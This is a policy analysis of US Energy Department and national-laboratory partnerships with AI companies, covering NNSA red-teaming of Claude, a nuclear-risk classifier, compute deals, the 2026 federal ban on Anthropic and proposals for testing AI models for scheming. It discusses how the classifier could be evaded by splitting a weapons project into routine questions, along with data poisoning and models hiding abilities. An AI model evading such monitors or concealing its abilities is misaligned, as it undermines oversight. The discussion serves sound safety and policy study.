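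The 2026 department-wide facility safety order, which rewrote the rule for plutonium buildings, apparently started from text written to get new reactors running quickly. In it, the end of a list runs into the next sentence, producing the garbled phrase "Configuration Management Facility safety requirements". The Office of Nuclear Energy's reactor order of August 2025 contains the same mistake.

AI therefore arrived alongside a wider push for speed that will benefit AI projects. The August batch also included revised orders on research agreements with companies and on the research money that laboratories direct themselves.

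The change most relevant to AI is in the quality assurance order. The 2024 version covered all software, with stricter requirements where the risks were greater, so it applied to an AI program that chooses a robot's next experiment. The software rules in the 2026 version cover such a program only if a safety or hazard analysis cites it, or if the laboratory chooses to include it. A laboratory can therefore keep the program under those rules by naming it in the hazard analysis for the robots.

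## What did AI companies and the laboratories do for each other from 2024 to 2026?

AI companies and the laboratories were working together well before the Genesis Mission. The first two agreements, in 2024, covered testing models for dangerous knowledge. Most later ones supplied laboratory staff with AI tools or computers. Almost everything public about these deals comes from the companies and the department, so the table shows what they announced, which may differ from what they delivered.

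| Date | Partners | What the companies offered | What the government side offered | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2024 | Anthropic and NNSA | Claude models to test; later a classifier | Nuclear experts; a list of risk indicators | Test scores for the classifier, but no red-teaming results |
| July 2024 | OpenAI and Los Alamos | GPT-4o | Biologists and laboratory benches | The design of the study |
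| January 2025 | OpenAI and Los Alamos, with Microsoft | A reasoning model | The Venado supercomputer; users at three weapons laboratories | Intended uses |
| July 2025 | Anthropic and Livermore | Claude for about 10,000 staff | A large, prestigious customer | Intended uses |
| October 2025 | AMD, Nvidia, Oracle and others with Oak Ridge and Argonne | Chips, machines and some of the capital | Sites, electricity and public money | Names and sizes of the machines |
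| December 2025 | 24 organisations and the department | Mostly access to models, computing and engineers | A role in the Genesis Mission | A list of signatories; some companies' plans |

### OpenAI's two agreements with Los Alamos

In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether an AI model helps people do hands-on biology. OpenAI had already run a written test, in which 50 biologists and 50 students did tasks related to creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. With GPT-4, accuracy was higher by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, differences too small to rule out chance. A person who writes a good answer about growing cells may still fail to grow them, so the written test could not show whether GPT-4 helps with lab work.

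The Los Alamos study was designed to test that practical skill. Experts and novices would use GPT-4o's vision and voice features to help them carry out harmless standard procedures, such as growing cells, separating them in a centrifuge and inserting foreign genetic material. These procedures stand in for dangerous work that needs similar skills. OpenAI had the model, and Los Alamos had the laboratory space, the biologists and a group that assesses AI risks. In June 2025 OpenAI still described the work as continuing. Neither partner appears to have published full results, so outsiders can judge the study's design, which was sensible, but not its findings.

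The second agreement had a different purpose, which was to give scientists at all three weapons laboratories access to one of OpenAI's reasoning models. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install the model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with Nvidia chips. This meant putting the model's weights on a government machine, outside OpenAI's own systems. The planned uses ranged from protecting the power grid to basic physics, and included work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. For the nuclear work, OpenAI promised to review uses selectively and to provide advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. This gave OpenAI a small part in safety at the laboratories, although it was advising on its own product.

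### Red-teaming Claude for nuclear secrets

NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's models in April 2024, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. NNSA staff tested whether people could use the model to help develop a weapon. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot, which also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was due to run until February 2025.

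Anthropic could not have done this alone, because telling a dangerous answer from a harmless mistake takes classified knowledge, which a private company generally can't hold. The work also suited the government's plans at the time. In October 2024, President Biden had asked the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

Wendin Smith, the NNSA official who spoke for the project, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation. People in that field study how a terrorist group or another country might get a bomb, and Anthropic was drawing on the agency's knowledge of this. The announcements mention no role for the engineers who design strong links and weak links, and there is no sign that Anthropic also received advice on how to make a product fail safely.

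Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found. In its May 2025 safety report on the Claude 4 models, the company wrote that NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance with it. Anthropic's staff may therefore know little about which answers worried the testers.

### From a list of indicators to a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that help distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's staff use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email, and announced the classifier in August 2025.

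NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its classified examples, and Anthropic couldn't show NNSA its users' private conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 test cases, a number reported in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier, NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

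By Anthropic's account, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall it labelled 96.2 per cent correctly. It passed the other 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts as benign. (Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported this error the wrong way round and later corrected it.)

The published figures also show roughly what was in the test. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, the overall accuracy is:

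1 − 0.052 × *h* = 0.962, so *h* ≈ 0.73

In a set of 300, that makes about 219 harmful prompts and 81 harmless ones, with about 11 harmful prompts missed.

No false alarms in 81 attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the same arithmetic that applies to clean trials of a model, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. That matters because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. Suppose that users have a million conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are real attempts to develop a weapon:

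| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 per cent | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 3.6 per cent | about 36,000 | 1 in 381 |

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then used a second tool to summarise several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to identify them as harmless. Filtering out false alarms therefore depends a good deal on the second tool, which the 96 per cent figure doesn't include.

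The evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is weaker. It flagged deliberately alarming prompts that some of Anthropic's red-teamers sent during routine tests, without knowing it was running. This was a useful blind test, but Anthropic's announcement gives no count of those prompts or of any misses. It also describes the classifier as an experimental addition that monitors "a percentage of Claude traffic". If that were 10 per cent, the classifier would catch only about 9.5 per cent of harmful conversations, even if it performed as well as it did in the test.

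NNSA also supplied both the test prompts and the indicators, so a high score shows that the classifier learned NNSA's list. The score doesn't show how the classifier would handle an engineer who splits a weapons project into routine questions about metallurgy, timing circuits and machine tools, unless NNSA included such patterns.

### Was there a threat to guard against?

The best reason to doubt that the classifier is needed is Livermore's Nth Country Experiment. In the mid-1960s, the laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and after about three years they had a design that probably would have worked. Enriched uranium or plutonium is much harder to get than a design, and a chatbot can't supply the material. A model trained on public text also shouldn't contain classified facts unless someone has leaked them, so the classifier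 may protect little information that isn't already in a good library.

Livermore's volunteers, however, had doctorates in physics and plenty of time. A capable model might give a weaker team similar help in weeks, and might also help with enrichment and machining. It could also combine public facts into an answer that a government scientist would have to classify. Only people with clearances can judge whether today's models do this. NNSA's experts saw the results and went on to build a safeguard. That is some evidence that the risk matters, though agencies seldom conclude that their own specialty is unimportant.

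Outsiders can't settle the question while the red-teaming results stay secret. The classifier is probably worth running even if the threat is small, because such software costs little and Anthropic has a way to filter out false alarms. But on the public evidence, the classifier doesn't prove that AI models had become a nuclear danger, or that any such danger is now under control.

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with other large AI companies. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt it. Sharing the approach may be the most valuable part of the project, since someone whom Claude flags can switch to a competitor's model.

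### Claude for 10,000 people at Livermore

Anthropic's other large project with a weapons laboratory was commercial. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Livermore would offer Claude to its entire staff of about 10,000 after a pilot. The laboratory had been trying out AI models on a large scale since the start of the year. In February about 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own research problems, and in March about 3,200 people attended an AI event at Livermore.

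The announced uses include fusion research, writing code for supercomputers, designing materials for 3D printing, and analysing data after a nuclear, chemical or biological release. The company also lists nuclear deterrence. It mentions teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", but does not claim that anyone used Claude on classified work.

The announcement describes access controls, encryption and logs of who used the system. These protect the laboratory's data, but they don't help an engineer notice an error that Claude has introduced into a simulation. The laboratory still relies on its ordinary checks for that.

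Anthropic's post about its partnership with Livermore is a reasonable guide to what the laboratory bought, but it is also an advertisement. It calls the partnership a "blueprint" for other laboratories and ends by inviting interested organisations to contact Anthropic's public sector sales staff. It gives no price and reports no measured gain in productivity.

### Supercomputers and 24 signatures

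The chip and computing deals involve far more money. In October 2025 AMD and the department announced a partnership worth about $1 billion in public and private funds for two computers at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. An official told Reuters that the department would host the machines, the companies would provide them and pay the capital costs, and both sides would share the computing power. A day later the department, Nvidia and Oracle announced two machines for Argonne. The larger, Solstice, would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia agreed to supply Los Alamos with two computers, one of them for classified weapons work.

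Sharing a machine with a company gives a laboratory capacity much sooner than an ordinary purchase, which tends to take years. The company gets a large showcase for its chips and a site with power and cooling, which AI companies are struggling to find. But sharing also makes the laboratory depend on a partner whose own customers want the same computing time.

On 18 December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations for the Genesis Mission. They included:

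- chipmakers, such as AMD, Intel and Nvidia;
- cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle;
- developers of frontier models, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI;
- smaller ventures, such as Periodic Labs, which builds AI for materials science, and XPRIZE, which runs prize contests.

The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which usually record what the parties hope to do and commit neither side to spending money. Some companies also made specific offers. Google DeepMind, for example, promised scientists at all 17 laboratories early access to its "AI co-scientist".

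Anthropic's statement is more typical. The company "seeks to provide" access to Claude and a team of engineers, who "can develop" agents and connections to scientific instruments. It also "aspires to expand" its existing arrangements. The partnership covers energy, biology and scientific productivity, and one suggested use is speeding up permits for energy projects. Testing Claude for dangerous abilities isn't among the three fields, and the nuclear classifier appears only as a past project, although the biology plans include warning systems for pandemics and biological threats. In return, Anthropic expects to learn how scientists work with AI and apply those lessons to its products.

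The pledges at the Genesis summit in July 2026 were larger and more concrete, so some of these intentions evidently became offers. Neither side has published an account of what each partner delivered.

### The order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon separately moved to designate the company a risk to national security, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. Both decisions followed a dispute over a military contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose.

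The President's order also covered the Energy Department, which had no part in that quarrel. Claude was available across Livermore and at Lawrence Berkeley at the time, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. An NNSA spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

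Accounts of the deadline differ. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, most agencies had to stop immediately and only the Pentagon had six months. Salem reported six months for agencies generally, and NASA told reporters it would meet a six-month deadline. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, ended the deal that offered Claude to agencies for $1 a year. That probably didn't cancel Livermore's subscription, because the laboratory had adopted Claude separately.

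Several agencies switched away from Claude within days. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that about 100 Treasury engineers had been using Claude to write code, and a spokesman said they moved to rival products "easily". The health department turned Claude off but told staff to wait for formal guidance before making permanent changes. The Energy Department did not answer FedScoop's questions about its plans.

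Read literally, the order to stop using Claude also stops the government from checking whether Claude helps people build nuclear weapons, because NNSA can't red-team a model without using it. Anthropic could still monitor conversations without the government, since the classifier runs on its own systems and the company already had NNSA's list of indicators. But that list would still be based on NNSA's tests of older models.

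It is unclear whether the tests stopped. Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, still listed radiological and nuclear risks in its contents. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview listed tests for chemical and biological risks but had no nuclear section. The timing is consistent with the order, but the change may instead reflect the new version of Anthropic's safety policy, adopted in February, whose categories the Mythos card follows. In the card, Anthropic also thanks unnamed government organisations for testing the model on several risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. NNSA could be one of these organisations.

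### Where things stood after the court rulings

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked both the President's order and the Pentagon's designation. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by June some agency technology officials wanted to use Anthropic's Mythos model to protect their networks, but complained that the White House had not told them how to get it. The White House had been repairing relations with the company, but a new clash that month took Anthropic's models offline for a time, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

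On 27 August, six months after the order, the California judge ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the Pentagon could identify no credible threat and was punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's position.

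The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not perform national security tasks. In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

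The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in work for the Defense Department. It doesn't govern the Energy Department, which includes NNSA. But the weapons laboratories also do Pentagon-funded projects, and a Livermore engineer probably can't use Claude on those, even if the laboratory allows it for fusion research.

The laboratories could have fared much worse. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have covered Bechtel and the University of California, which help to run Livermore, and Honeywell, whose subsidiary runs Sandia.

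The Energy Department does not appear to have published the outcome of its contract review, and neither NNSA nor Anthropic has announced whether the nuclear tests continue. The laboratories have not said publicly whether their staff still use Claude. A laboratory manager who wants to sign a long contract with Anthropic has good reason to hesitate, given the August decision on one designation, the September decision on the other and the lack of a public result from the review.

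### Whose aims did each deal serve?

Only the two agreements of 2024 were mainly about testing models for dangerous knowledge. They served the protective side of the laboratories' work and gave OpenAI and Anthropic expertise they lacked. They also helped the companies commercially, though that doesn't rule out a sincere interest in testing. Anthropic's tests with NNSA showed that Claude could run in a top secret environment, and Axios described this as opening the way to similar partnerships with other agencies. The week before it disclosed the tests, Anthropic launched a partnership with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to intelligence agencies.

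The laboratories wanted to work faster and the companies wanted important users, and the arrangements for staff to use AI at Livermore and on Venado served both aims. These arrangements may also make the country safer, for example if Claude helps Livermore track a radioactive plume, but that depends on what scientists do with the tools. The computing deals met both sides' need for more capacity. The December memoranda were mainly useful for publicity, at least at the time. A month after the Genesis Mission's launch, they let the department show that industry supported it, and they put 24 organisations on a White House guest list.

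The difficulty of replacing a partner is a better guide to a deal's value than the deal's size. Livermore could replace Claude with a competitor's model, as the Treasury's engineers did with little trouble. Argonne could switch to AMD chips, and Oak Ridge to Nvidia chips. But no company or university could have given Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators based on classified knowledge. That project cost very little compared with a supercomputer, and the February 2026 order did not exempt it.

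## What happens when the laboratories work on AI safety itself?

NNSA could test Claude only because Anthropic cooperated, but the laboratories also study AI risks for federal sponsors. Most of the work they have made public is about attackers, misuse or unreliable results, and very little is about models that pursue goals nobody intended, a central worry for many AI safety researchers.

### Oak Ridge's security centre

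Oak Ridge set up its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023. Its partners included research offices of the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security, according to FORNL (2023), a group of the laboratory's supporters. The centre expanded an older programme on AI for science and national security to address threats "already present" as governments and industries adopt AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*. Inside Defense reported that the centre's experts worried most about data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious examples in a model's training data, and about adversaries exploiting existing weaknesses.

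The centre now studies the whole chain from chips and data suppliers to the people who use a system. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* also lists drones, satellite imagery, AI on very small devices, and the monitoring that supports nuclear non-proliferation. The centre's most distinctive resource is the Frontier supercomputer. A tool called Photon uses Frontier to run many attack scenarios at once, according to Oak Ridge's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*.

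Large-scale testing helps most with rare failures. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an attack that works once in 10,000 times. But a program still has to recognise each success, which is easy when a model leaks a password but hard when it gives subtly dangerous advice.

The Department of Energy also supports safety work for the industries it serves. The department says its Mjölnir AI Testbed lets electric utilities and their suppliers run the same attacks on several models and compare how easily each one can be manipulated or made to leak information. A utility could use the results to choose a model for its control room.

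### Three papers from Livermore and Argonne

Image classifiers can be almost perfect on ordinary pictures and still fail when an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, all at Livermore, examined whether larger models and more data would solve this. They trained classifiers of different sizes on a standard set of small images and measured how accuracy under attack improved with scale. Their best model classified 74 per cent of the images correctly under attack, about three points above the previous record. The trend suggested that accuracy would level off at about 90 per cent. In a small trial, people seemed to level off at about the same point because some of the altered images no longer matched their labels, which means that some of the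 classifiers' apparent errors were faults in the test.

Livermore staff also worked with university researchers on *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether compressing a language model to run on cheaper hardware makes it less trustworthy. The team applied five compression methods to three models and checked eight aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and resistance to attack. Storing each weight in four bits did little harm, but using three bits or deleting half the weights did a good deal of harm, some of which did not show up in ordinary performance scores. The results of a safety test on a full-sized model may therefore not apply to a compressed copy.

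Argonne's work has focused on whether scientists can rely on a model. *EAIRA* (Cappello and colleagues, 2025) mainly contributes a method for judging AI research assistants. It combines multiple-choice questions, open questions, controlled trials on research problems, and records of how scientists use the models in their work. The last two address a weakness of question-based tests, since a model can answer factual questions correctly and still mislead a scientist over a week's work.

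| Concern | Work at the laboratories |
|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | Oak Ridge's centre; the Mjölnir testbed; Livermore's image classifiers |
| Reliability | Sandia's Trusted AI programme; Argonne's evaluation method; the compression study |
| Misuse | NNSA's nuclear tests; Los Alamos's biology study with OpenAI |
| Unintended goals | None of these as a main subject |

The projects in the table are examples, not a complete list, and classified work may look different. Some of the research is still useful to people who worry about models having unintended goals. For instance, containing a model that might be trying to escape requires secure computers. But a model that resists every outside attacker can still deceive its own operators, and none of these projects was mainly designed to detect that.

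### The testing role that Biden assigned

In a memorandum of 24 October 2024, President Biden divided the government's testing of frontier models between departments. The Commerce Department, through its AI Safety Institute, became the main contact for AI companies. It would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for "system autonomy", which made it mainly responsible for testing whether a model might do harm on its own initiative. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risk.

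NNSA had 120 days to start building a capability for "rapid systematic testing" of nuclear and radiological risks. It was to include automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers and a secure way to transfer models to classified computers. Testers would examine each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that can bring out hidden abilities or stop a model from refusing requests. Each year the department would send the President its findings, any corrective action it recommended, and a statement of how adequate its methods were. Requiring that statement is a good rule because testers have to disclose when finding no risk is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

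The memorandum also gave the department a smaller part in chemical and biological testing, and 270 days to start a pilot project offering experts and facilities for classified tests.

The timetable was slow for companies that release models every few months. If a developer gave NNSA a model on 1 March, NNSA had until 31 March to finish its first evaluation, then another 30 days to share the results with Commerce, which was supposed to pass serious findings to the developer. A warning could therefore arrive on 30 April and still be on time. If the developer had released the model in mid-April, the public would already have been using it for two weeks.

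In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to coordinate this work. The institute chaired it, and the first members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members would develop tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of the ten, as it announced in *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024).

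### What is left of it in late 2026

All of NNSA's deadlines fell after President Trump took office in January 2025. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says Biden's version burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. These complaints have little to do with testing models for nuclear risk.

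The public text of the new memorandum does not assign that testing to anyone. It instructs the Energy Secretary to use the Genesis Mission to apply AI to national security, and to help build partnerships that protect American AI companies from theft and attack. Those partnerships may include joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff. A classified annex was due by early September and could assign a role in nuclear-related testing.

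NNSA also still has money for the work, and it doesn't need a presidential memorandum to do it. In December 2025 the federal Technology Modernization Fund began a $28.4 million investment in NNSA, shared between AI testing and two unrelated projects on wildfires and radiological emergencies. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* says that NNSA's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". Biden had asked for that ability more than a year earlier. NNSA has so far committed about 27 per cent of the money. It intends to use the AI share to build and deploy its own models as well as to test them.

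Other agencies received the newer testing and research jobs:

- *Cyber risk.* The National Security Agency, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order does not name the Energy Department. Companies can volunteer to give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, which is about as long as NNSA alone had for a first evaluation under Biden's timetable.
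- *Understanding and controlling models.* The administration's AI plan of July 2025 gave a research programme on interpretability (how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour), AI control and resistance to attack to the Pentagon's research agency, according to DARPA (2026). Commerce's centre and the National Science Foundation are its partners. Of all the federal programmes described here, this is probably the closest to the problem of unintended goals.

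Commentators disagree about whether policy is becoming more cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the June memorandum puts speed of adoption ahead of governance. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June directives as a turn toward caution after a period when companies could act fairly freely. Klare has a point about cyber risk, where the government now asks for early access to models. The first reading fits the Energy Department better, since the new memorandum's public text drops the department's lead role in testing for nuclear risk and tells it to apply AI to national security.

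Commerce's institute has survived but been renamed twice, first as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and more recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TRAINS had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, but in June Trump revoked the memorandum it was meant to carry out. CAISSI is weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November.

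The centre's staff have also begun reporting informally to the White House. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there, under the national cyber director and Kratsios, who also promotes the Genesis Mission (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The same month Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It is not yet clear how the force and the centre will divide the work.

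### What the laboratories have that others lack

The laboratories are hardest to replace in work on nuclear weapons. When NNSA began testing Claude, agency official Wendin Smith called NNSA "uniquely situated" for such evaluations, according to Axios. Anthropic agreed, saying in a statement quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) that the secrecy of weapons information makes the job hard "for a private company acting alone". The indicator list that NNSA gave Anthropic is good evidence for both statements.

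AI companies have found a partial way around their lack of classified information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports on meetings with nuclear experts, who acknowledged how difficult progress is without such information. They proposed concentrating on earlier steps toward a weapon, such as stealing nuclear material and attacking the computers and fences that protect it. A company can study much of that without clearances, but it still can't judge whether a model's answer about weapon design is right.

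Computing is also an advantage, but a less exclusive one. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, which Senators Manchin and Murkowski introduced in 2024, cites the laboratories' 40,000 staff and the stewardship programme's classified computers. Photon shows what an exascale machine can do for testing. But the largest AI companies also have enormous computers, so the laboratories' machines matter most to academics, small non-profit groups, and anyone who needs to run a model in a classified setting. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* counts the laboratories' decades of archived data as a critical asset, but the data are mainly useful for training scientific models and are of little use for safety research.

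The claim that the laboratories' experience with rare, catastrophic failures carries over to AI has the least evidence behind it. The closest case is Sandia's effort to develop certification for AI-based systems, but the laboratory has not yet shown that the method works on a frontier model. NNSA's best-known AI safety project drew on its counterterrorism staff, not its weapon-safety engineers.

### Secrecy, sponsors and promotion

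NNSA's red-teaming results remain secret, and under Biden's memorandum its yearly assessments would have gone to the President with no requirement to publish anything. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a list of the weapons questions that a model answers well would help someone trying to build a weapon. But secrecy also hides weak tests and prevents other researchers from building on the results.

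Moving the work to an unclassified agency doesn't guarantee openness either. Commerce's centre stopped publishing even though it isn't a nuclear agency, and in September the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The chemistry test DualChem is a workable compromise between secrecy and publication. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, developed its 600 questions with Commerce's centre and keeps them private so that models can't learn the answers. It published the overall results for about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. The best reached about 67 per cent. The models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through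 CAISSI partnership* (2026). NNSA could publish nuclear scores in the same form, perhaps with less detail, without revealing the questions.

DualChem also shows how sponsors choose research questions. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry. Oak Ridge's list of topics similarly matches the needs of its federal customers, who want drones and sensors that keep working when an enemy interferes. University researchers also depend on sponsors, but a laboratory's sponsor may be the agency that plans to use the system, and it may not want to pay for research that could delay it. A laboratory director can use discretionary money to fund research that sponsors don't want, but usually for no more than three years.

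The most serious objection is that the department also promotes AI. In 2024 Jill Hruby, then NNSA's administrator, spoke of a duty both to evaluate AI's potential impacts and to "harness AI for nuclear and national security missions", according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. The emphasis has since shifted toward promotion. The department's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, updated May 2026) opens by calling the Genesis Mission "a defining moment in American history". NNSA has also sought partners to develop "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering. Many safety researchers would rank self-improvement among the abilities that most need independent testing.

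Congress has acted on this kind of conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's forerunner, both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished the agency and gave its regulatory work to a separate commission. The Commerce Department has some of the same conflict, because its standards agency, NIST, joined the Genesis Mission in August with two projects, on manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST 2026). But a bad test result would embarrass the Energy Department more, because it leads the mission.

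AI safety can also come to mean only national security. The Commerce Department's AI centre dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025. The June 2026 memorandum defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, which would not cover a secure model that misleads its users. But the memorandum directs agencies to prioritise research on "steerability" and "controllability", and it defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. A laboratory proposing to study unintended goals in AI systems could reasonably cite those words.

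Critics disagree about which meaning of safety is in danger. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have replaced the engineering meaning, preventing harm to people and their surroundings, with vaguer talk of alignment. By their standard, Sandia's work on certification is closer to safety than much research on deceptive models. They also cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and leave others to decide how much of it is acceptable. That is a sensible limit for a laboratory, which can report how often a model helps with a dangerous task but shouldn't decide alone whether the figure is low enough.

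### Energy or Commerce?

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the strongest proposal to put AI testing in the Energy Department. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to join a testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that refused would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The department would run classified tests and, within 360 days of the law's enactment, recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress.

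Unlike most of the laboratories' current research, the bill deals directly with unintended goals. It covers loss of control and "scheming behavior", such as a model hiding its true abilities. Its definition of loss of control is too loose because it includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would apply to a chatbot that ignores a word limit.

The bill bars the release of a model if its developer refuses to cooperate with the tests, but not if the model does badly in them. Congress would have to decide later whether to add the power to block a model because of its results.

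By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to create a regulator in the Commerce Department instead, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer.

| Proposal | Department | Can the government block a dangerous model? | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | Energy | No, only one whose developer won't take part | Classified tests, including for scheming |
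| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Commerce | Yes | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Commerce | Yes | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Commerce | Yes | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill gives no reason for choosing the Department of Energy. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) says the programme is needed to protect national security, civil liberties and workers. The laboratories know a great deal about national security but have no special knowledge of civil liberties or protecting workers. According to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, the Manchin and Murkowski bill did argue for the department, citing its staff and computers, and would also have required it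 to evaluate AI risks. But that bill was mainly about building AI, so it would have made the same department responsible for both building AI and evaluating its risks.

The best official argument for Commerce is the division of work in Biden's memorandum, which gave companies one main contact and let specialist agencies supply the classified tests. Commerce also already has a centre and relationships with developers. A regulator has to explain its decisions in public and hear objections, which is easier in a department that does most of its work without clearances. But the centre has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it would need far more money and staff to regulate the largest AI companies.

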